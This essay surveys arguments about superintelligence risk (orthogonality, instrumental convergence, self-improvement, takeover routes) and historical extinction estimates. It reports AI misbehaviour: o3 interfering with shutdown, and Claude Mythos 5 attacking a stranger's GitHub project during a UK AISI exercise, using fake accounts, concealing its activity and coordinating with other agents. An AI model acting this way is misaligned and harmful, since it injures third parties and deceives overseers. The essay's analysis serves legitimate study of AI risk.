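People have three different fears about a dangerous superintelligence. Some imagine a capricious machine, which might turn on people for no reason that anyone could find. A machine with a steady goal might destroy people because its designers specified the goal badly. Or a machine might do exactly what its owner wants, and the owner might be a person, company or government that cares about nobody else.

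Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) treated badly specified goals and selfish ownership as separate risks. A team might deliberately build a superintelligence that serves only a select group, or a well-meaning team might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". The main argument about extinction concerns the well-meaning team. An obedient superintelligence could be terrible in the hands of a tyrant, an outcome Bostrom had already listed among the existential risks he called "shrieks". But most tyrants want people left alive to rule, and preventing this outcome means controlling the owners.

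The argument predicts that a superintelligence would have stable goals, which is close to the opposite of caprice. A system with a definite goal has a reason to keep it, since a later version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. Its methods might still surprise everyone. A beginner who plays a grandmaster cannot predict the moves but can predict who will win. People who fear superintelligence are making the same kind of prediction, so they can accept much of what Vinge wrote about the opaque wall across the future and still expect disaster.

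Bostrom gave two examples that later writers have often repeated. In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Its designers wanted the answer for some human purpose, but they mistakenly made a subgoal the machine's top goal, so its only goal is to find the answer. In the 2003 paper, a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In neither case does the machine act out of hatred. Bostrom also described a subtler failure, in which the machine creates a world that people today might call desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

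The argument behind these examples has four steps:

1. AI systems that are good enough at AI research improve AI systems, so capability rises quickly.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A system that is far enough ahead of everyone else can impose its goal on the world.

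The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the designers will fail to give the system a goal acceptable to people. Without this premise, the four steps describe a very powerful machine that could just as well be benevolent.

### AI that improves AI

Good's loop explodes only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. Bostrom took this possibility seriously in 2003. He thought reaching human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and that the last stage might take days. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so one artificial researcher could soon become many, as long as there was hardware to run them.

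The philosopher David Thorstad replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such growth would be extraordinary and that its defenders have offered little evidence for it. Discoveries usually get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research also has bottlenecks, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to open. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in results, as in the strength of chess programs.

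Economists have a simple model of how discoveries get harder. Let *A* be the quality of a technology and *L* the amount of research on improving it. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *L*^λ / *A*^β, where λ measures how much extra research helps and β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows as *A* rises. But suppose the technology is AI software and AI does all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research, so *L* rises in proportion to *A* and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

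Bloom's figures support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. The growth rate stayed roughly constant, so in this model λ/β was about 21 divided by 4, or five. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without preventing an explosion. The ratio is less clear for software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it for several kinds of program in 2024 and got values above and below one. Bottlenecks are the better objection, because the model assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. If artificial researchers also need chips for their experiments, *L* will not keep pace with *A*.

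Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are directly relevant to this step, but they are hard to make well. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on 246 real tasks in their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster.

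AI tools have improved greatly since then. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Doing a large share of the work does not necessarily make research much faster. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster.

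Google DeepMind found even less of an effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. It also reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The next month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. AI plainly helps to improve AI now, but none of these figures shows that each round of improvement makes the next one larger.

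### Intelligence and morality

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky still thought that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. If moral truths exist, he reasoned, a mind much better than ours would discover them and act on them, and if they do not exist, it hardly matters what happens. He concluded that people should build such a mind as fast as possible, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute to speed up the development of AI.

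Yudkowsky first worked on an AI's goals as a fallback, in case he was wrong about moral truth. This led to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which rejected both the rebellious robots of science fiction and his own earlier optimism. He argued that evolution made people selfish and fond of power because those traits helped their ancestors reproduce, and that a machine would not have them unless somebody put them there. It would also lack the kindness that evolution gave people. He proposed that an AI should treat its goals as a possibly mistaken account of what its programmers meant, and their corrections as evidence, which would give it a reason to accept correction. He gave up his old view gradually and reluctantly, and wrote in 2008 that his original plan, had it worked, could have destroyed the world.

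Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the principle the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued that almost any amount of this skill can go with almost any final goal. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He thought people resist the thesis because they have only met human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

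A moral realist might answer that some truths motivate anyone who understands them. Bostrom pointed out that David Hume would have disagreed, since Hume thought beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume being right, because a strong enough desire could override a system's moral beliefs, or the system could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.

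Bostrom borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting how much a machine could do.

Others have argued that intelligent systems would become moral for practical reasons. Mark Waser wrote in 2008 that ethical behaviour is an attractor for such systems, meaning a state they tend towards. This seems plausible among rough equals who need one another's cooperation. Bostrom replied that a system which cooperates only because it benefits from doing so will stop when it no longer benefits, and a superintelligence might reach that point suddenly.

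Ben Goertzel, an AI developer and transhumanist who reviewed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Goertzel 2015), has a better objection. From 2010 on, he complained that people who make this argument show that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then treat it as likely. The orthogonality thesis does leave that gap because, as Bostrom noted, it doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. But he guessed that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

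That guess looks dated. In 2012 it was natural to imagine programmers writing a goal down, and "calculate pi" is much shorter than "promote human welfare". Developers now train a neural network on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust its behaviour with examples and rewards, instead of writing down a goal. Such a model usually understands what people mean by welfare, so a literal-minded paperclip maker is now a less natural fear. But the model may understand what people want without pursuing it, and its developers cannot simply inspect it to see what it does pursue.

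An experiment at Anthropic bears on whether designers can give an AI the goals they intend. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on this test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

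Encouragingly, good behaviour can carry over to situations quite unlike the training. But the experiment also shows how a developer could get an excellent score from a model that has only learned to pass the test. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

### Resources and shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He used "drives" for tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example was a chess robot. It can't play chess when switched off, so it will resist being unplugged. More computers would help it play better, so it will break into other machines and copy itself. In a lecture in March 2008 (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009), he compared the robot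 to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

The robot would also protect its goal. Omohundro imagined an arsonist persuading a book-loving machine to want to burn books instead. The machine would then work against everything it had cared about, so it has a strong reason to guard against such changes. Bostrom used the same reasoning to argue, more hopefully, that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. Designers may get very few chances to correct a machine's goal, whether the machine is friendly or not.

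Omohundro also thought that self-improving systems would increasingly resemble the rational agents in economics textbooks. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep driving from one city to the next, and could spend all its money on petrol. Omohundro expected a system that can rewrite itself to remove such inconsistencies and end up maximizing a single measure of value. Bostrom doubted that the pressure to become consistent was so strong. An agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistent preferences loses little by having them, and may save a lot of effort by not correcting them.

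He kept the underlying idea, that the same few subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals, and called it instrumental convergence. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return without any drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would disrupt their other goals.

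One exception, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, is an agent that deliberately acquires a desire for revenge and lets its rivals know, so that they will leave it alone. Bostrom argued that modest goals are less safe than they look. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check the count. It would stop only if checking had some drawback under its goals, or if another action served those goals better.

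*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objected that a program's goals mean nothing outside the space its programmers have defined for it to search. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which choose among legal moves, because no legal move stops a person from pulling the plug. To resist being unplugged, Omohundro's robot would need to know about plugs and people as well as chess. But developers now routinely connect AI models to the internet and let them write and run their own programs, which makes the space of possible actions very large.

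Drexler asked why anyone would build the dangerous kind of system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that AI would develop as a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as designing a circuit or translating a document. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI could still improve AI, but no single system would need a long-term goal or control over the rest. This is much the same idea as his nanofactory, in which capable parts are fixed in place and people supply the instructions.

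The usual reply is that people will pay for agents that carry out long projects without constant supervision, and developers have already built them. Drexler can answer that even an agent can have a limited task, a budget and a deadline. The disagreement is then whether these limits also restrict what the agent will do before the deadline.

In an early experiment on shutdown in 2025, Palisade Research, an American organization that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had OpenAI's o3 model solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model was told that the computer was about to shut down. It interfered with the shutdown in most runs, and still did so in 7 runs out of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then reworded the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority over the task, and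 the resistance disappeared. The model seems to have been trying to finish its work, which is roughly what Omohundro predicted.

### The Mythos 5 incident

A more serious case occurred by accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, was running an exercise in which AI agents had to hack into a simulated network and find protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to see what the models could do at their best. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved.

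Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 first failed with the intended methods. It then found that one of the simulated machines regularly connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and wrongly treated a stranger's project there as part of the network it had to break into. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer rejected the code, Mythos 5 created fake accounts and used them to insist that the code was safe. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when time ran out.

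Mythos 5 created fake identities because they helped it solve the exercise, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Infobae reports Anthropic's view that the model was pursuing no goals of its own and stayed focused on its assigned task throughout. The task had a time limit, as Drexler would want, and the limit ended the attack, but only after Mythos 5 had already attacked a stranger.

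The design of the test contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, so the incident supports the claim about useful subgoals much better than the claim about self-preservation.

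Mythos 5 might have believed that everyone it dealt with was part of the exercise. AISI investigated this, and in October it classed the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model had not reliably acted as intended or respected its limits (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers recreated the situation in simulations. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. When asked, Mythos 5 often said that attacking would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked when allowed to continue in the same situations.

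*UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 tended to conclude, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It never wrongly argued that they were real, which suggests that its reasoning was shaped by the plan it already had.

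Anthropic got a different result in its own replays, at least for warnings that came early. Infobae reports that a warning added before the attack started cut the share of replays in which Mythos 5 went ahead from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the researchers inserted clear evidence that the developers were real. The two findings may be consistent if AISI's summaries described a plan that was already well advanced.

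Three other models did better, attacking in between 0% and 13% of Anthropic's replays, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models attacked less, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may explain the drop, which would mean that developers are learning to counteract the tendency. But the newer models may only have been better at recognizing a test, in which case the lower rates are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Not every company's newer models attacked less, either. AISI (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

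Such behaviour is still far from universal. Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four leading models working as coding assistants on safety research and confirmed no cases (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In September, Anthropic (2026) described four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three of them, and the fourth was among some transcripts the search had missed. These numbers are small, but a superintelligence capable of lasting damage would not need many opportunities to cause it.

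### Intelligence and power

Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be very powerful, and quite possibly without a rival. He thought that even one confined to an isolated computer and able to communicate only by text might persuade its keepers to let it out. As "preliminary experimental evidence", he cited a game Yudkowsky had played in 2002. Yudkowsky took the part of the AI and talked volunteers into releasing it, although they had been sure that nothing would persuade them. He never published the conversations, and a handful of games between acquaintances is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

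Early authors usually assumed that a superintelligence would gain power over the physical world through molecular nanotechnology. Bostrom thought it would develop this technology quickly, and the uses he listed included weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that it could begin by designing proteins, emailing the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and getting somebody to mix the results into a first crude nanosystem.

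The argument does not strictly depend on nanotechnology, and by 2012 Bostrom was writing of nanotechnology "or some alternative". The machine needs some way to overcome resistance and then keep itself running. Computers depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who work in them, so a machine that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop running. Nanotechnology would end that dependence almost at once. If Smalley was right that assemblers cannot work, the machine would have to rely on robots and factories, or on people it had paid, deceived or persuaded, which would take longer and give people more chances to notice.

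The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any one system would get so far ahead. When he debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, he argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread through trade and imitation. Farming and industry transformed the world without putting any single village or factory in charge of it. He expected AI to grow the same way, with many firms improving together. Yudkowsky replied that a project that could improve its own intelligence would not need to trade for other people's innovations, and that the small differences between human and chimpanzee brains had produced an enormous difference in power.

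So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. When AISI compared leading downloadable models with the best closed ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI also found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, so the leaders are ahead by perhaps one or two doublings, which is not enough to take over the world. But a lead of a few months would be enormous if the final stage took only days, as Bostrom thought it might.

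Competition between systems would also protect people only if some systems stayed on the side of humans. Bostrom admitted that nobody yet understood how superintelligences would behave if they suspected that others like them existed. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

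Kurzweil hoped people could avoid a contest with superintelligent machines by merging with them. In *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted that tiny robots in the brain would extend human thinking, so that people would themselves become the superintelligence. But in his timetable machines reach human level in 2029 and the merger takes place during the 2030s and after, so the machines would have to be safe for some years before anyone could join them. Merging also leaves open what goals the artificial part of the combined mind would have once it did most of the thinking. Kurzweil conceded that no purely technical strategy could protect people from a hostile AI more intelligent than they were.

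Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, made a simpler objection in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* in September 2026. He wrote that the paperclip story "confuses intelligence with power". He argued that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission. The public would protest, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers, much as people are now resisting data centres. He also complained of a catch-22, in which people who fear AI say that nobody could imagine what a superintelligence would do.

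Walsh is right that intelligence is not enough, and that anyone who predicts a takeover should explain how it would happen. The Mythos 5 incident supports him, since one sceptical maintainer defeated a very capable model twice. But planning officers and protesters can only obstruct a project they know about, and a machine that understood this would have reason to hide its project from them. When somebody challenged Mythos 5 in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on people being vigilant.

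## How likely each catastrophe has been judged to be

In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, Bostrom listed ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered virus fifth and accidental gray goo sixth. Asteroids were tenth and runaway global warming was last. Bostrom gave no probabilities for the individual items and offered the order as a basis for discussion.

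He ranked nanotechnology first because a destructive replicator seemed much simpler to develop than a worldwide defence against one. For a time, anyone who got hold of the technology might therefore be able to kill everyone. Governments would struggle to control a technology that needs no large factories. Even if defences arrived in time to stop terrorists, states might race to build nanotechnological weapons, and each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

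Bostrom ranked accidents lower because engineers could prevent them with safeguards like those the Foresight Institute had proposed. He doubted that these would always be enough. Nuclear engineers could in principle have built only power stations, which cannot destroy the planet, but the world ended up with large arsenals on hair-trigger alert, and he thought armies might use replicators just as dangerously.

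The short entry on superintelligence did not explain how likely designers were to get its goals wrong, so ranking it fourth was little more than a guess.

Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, setting the overall probability of existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame, which matters because a 25% chance of disaster within a century is far more urgent than the same chance within ten thousand years.

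### Estimates from 1996 to 2026

Later estimates usually give the chance of a catastrophe by a certain date, though they seldom use the same date. Aird (2020) collected many of them in a public database, including those of John Leslie, Toby Ord and the astronomer Martin Rees. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the guesses of people who attended a conference in Oxford that July. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote *12 Risks with infinite impact* for the Global Challenges Foundation.

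The most elaborate exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For months, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, tried to change one another's minds and earned money if they succeeded. The largest survey of AI researchers, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered the question in the table, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

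The most recent figures come from people who work on AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from existing models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

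| Date | Respondents | Question and horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | John Leslie | Extinction within five centuries | 30% or more |
| 2003 | Martin Rees | Present civilization fails to survive until 2100 | 50% or more |
| 2008 | Oxford conference (medians) | Extinction before 2100 | Total 19%; nanotechnology weapons 5%; superintelligent AI 5%; nanotechnology accident 0.5% |
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction, or collapse without recovery, within 100 years | AI 0–10%; nanotechnology 0.01% |
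| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | Total 1 in 6; unaligned AI 1 in 10; nanotechnology and four other risks together 1 in 50 |
| 2022 | Tournament experts (medians) | Extinction by 2100 | Total 6%; AI 3% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters (medians) | Extinction by 2100 | Total 1%; AI 0.38% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by AI, no date | Median 5%; mean 16.2% |
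| 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within ten years | Above 10% |
| 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction, no date | About 50% |
| 2026 | Marcus Williams | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Some of these figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods. If the risk is constant, Leslie's 30% over five centuries is about 7% per century, much less than the Oxford total. Rees gave the bleakest of the early estimates, but he was estimating whether civilization would survive, and it could collapse without humanity going extinct.

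People who have thought hard about AI also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given an estimate of 10–25%, but for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

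### Why nanotechnology fell and AI rose

In 2008 the Oxford respondents gave nanotechnology weapons and superintelligence the same 5% chance of causing human extinction. They gave nanotechnology weapons a 25% chance of killing at least a million people and a 10% chance of killing at least a billion, compared with 10% and 5% for superintelligence. Since they considered superintelligence as likely to cause extinction as to kill a billion people, they apparently thought that an AI able to do the second could also do the first.

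Seven years later Pamlin and Armstrong put nanotechnology at 0.01%, one five-hundredth of the Oxford figure for nanotechnology weapons, even though their estimate also covered permanent collapse. Ord gave no separate figure for nanotechnology, but included it in a 2% estimate that also covered dystopias, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. He put AI at 10%, more than half of his total for all risks.

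Arguments against gray goo do not explain the fall in the estimates very well, because the people at the Oxford conference could already have known about them. Freitas had worked out the physical limits in 2000, and Drexler had disowned the runaway scenario in 2004. The participants did rate nanotechnology accidents ten times less likely than nanotechnology weapons, which is roughly what Drexler would have advised.

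After 2008, AI advanced quickly and nobody built an assembler. The lack of an assembler is a good reason to lower estimates of the chance that one will cause a disaster by 2100, because less time remains for that to happen. The people making the estimates also changed what they worked on. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and that its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2012 the institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, had hired Armstrong and another researcher to work on AI safety. Researchers who spend years on one danger may come to judge it more likely, whether or not the evidence has changed.

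Some of the risk once attributed to nanotechnology may now be counted under AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a hostile superintelligence to use nanotechnology, and anyone who shares that view can attribute the resulting deaths to AI.

AI rose more in the rankings of risks than in survey estimates of its probability. The Oxford median was 5% in 2008. AI experts also gave 5% in 2017, when researchers asked about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction, and the median in the 2023 survey was 5% again. The timescale has changed more. The Oxford respondents gave estimates for the rest of the century, while Hubinger gives a higher figure for a single decade.

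### Adding up the ways to die

Bostrom described two ways to estimate the total risk. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, give each a probability and add them up. Adding slightly overstates the total, since humanity can only go extinct once. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each.

The Oxford respondents' median estimates of the chance of extinction were 5% each for nanotechnology weapons and AI, 4% for wars, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic, 0.5% for the worst nanotechnology accident, and less than 0.1% for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism combined. Multiplying the chances of surviving each danger gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.999, or about 84%, which leaves a 16% chance of extinction. The respondents' median for the total was 19%. The extra three points may reflect dangers not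 on the list, but medians do not have to add up, and the categories overlap, since armies could use nanotechnology weapons in a war.

Bostrom's indirect way of judging the risk starts from general facts about the world, most obviously that humanity still exists. Suppose people have existed for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. If the risk were one in 10,000 per century, the chance of surviving would be 82%. So the risk of extinction from natural disasters seems to be very low.

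Bostrom concluded that humanity's past survival does not show that it is hardy, because humanity could not have observed its own extinction. Even if asteroids or plagues sterilized almost every planet like the Earth, the few surviving observers would all see an unbroken record of survival, just as people do here. This bias, called an observation selection effect, arises because the evidence is available only to those who are around to see it.

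Observers can sometimes correct for the bias by using evidence other than their own survival. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the timing of planet formation to estimate that physics experiments had less than a one in a trillion chance per year of destroying the Earth. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

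Even a corrected record provides very little evidence about the risks of AI or nanotechnology, because nobody had either for most of those 2,000 centuries. It helps explain why most lists rank technology as a far greater risk than asteroids, but it cannot show how dangerous a new technology is.

The absence of visible aliens gives another indirect clue. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads through space must be very improbable, and Robin Hanson named this step the Great Filter. Humanity has already passed it if it is the origin of life, but it is still ahead if civilizations usually destroy themselves once they have advanced technology. Bostrom thought that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, especially if the life was complex, because it would make an early filter less likely. He thought the argument gave only subtle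 hints with current knowledge.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Very small probabilities have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagined a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

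*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

The report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw. Purely as an example, Ord and his colleagues also use one in a thousand for the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be by far the most likely explanation.

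The result depends heavily on the number they chose. Using two invented values instead, the total rises to one in 10,000 if the number is one in ten, and falls to two in a billion if it is one in a million. The possible flaw still accounts for half of that lower total.

Scientists probably get things wrong more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

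Their main case was particle physics. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists had calculated that its chance of turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. If each of the calculation's 30 or so steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere. It did have a gap because it ignored an observation selection effect, which Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for when the collider had already been running for five years.

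Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, went much further in a talk at Oxford. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's new collider would make a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. Several arguments that would not all fail together are a better defence, and Mangano and Steven Giddings had published a set of these. They argued that small black holes should evaporate. Any that did not should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If black holes somehow lost their charge and could consume the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

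The same reasoning applies to proofs that something is impossible. Smalley's argument against assemblers implies that diamond-based gray goo is impossible. A reader who thinks Smalley was 90% likely to be right still has to consider the 10% chance that he was wrong. For that case, the reader can turn to Freitas's physical limits and the difficulty of building a machine that eats everything.

For larger probabilities, possible flaws matter much less. They might change a 10% estimate to 10.001%, so they give no reason to double Ord's figure for AI. Allowing for flaws does lower extremely high estimates, though. If Yampolskiy's case has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the chance of doom would then be 50% (both numbers are invented), his estimate falls from 99.9% to about 97%, which makes survival 26 times as likely.

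### How much the numbers are worth

Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and a record of predicting other things is a poor substitute. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on existential risk.

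Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since many of them doubted that AI would become powerful this century. But AI could progress faster than they expected without killing everyone.

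Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

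Estimates also depend on who is asked, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophe have usually already decided that the subject is serious. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk a high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the talks was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers, though the organizers had also changed the question slightly.

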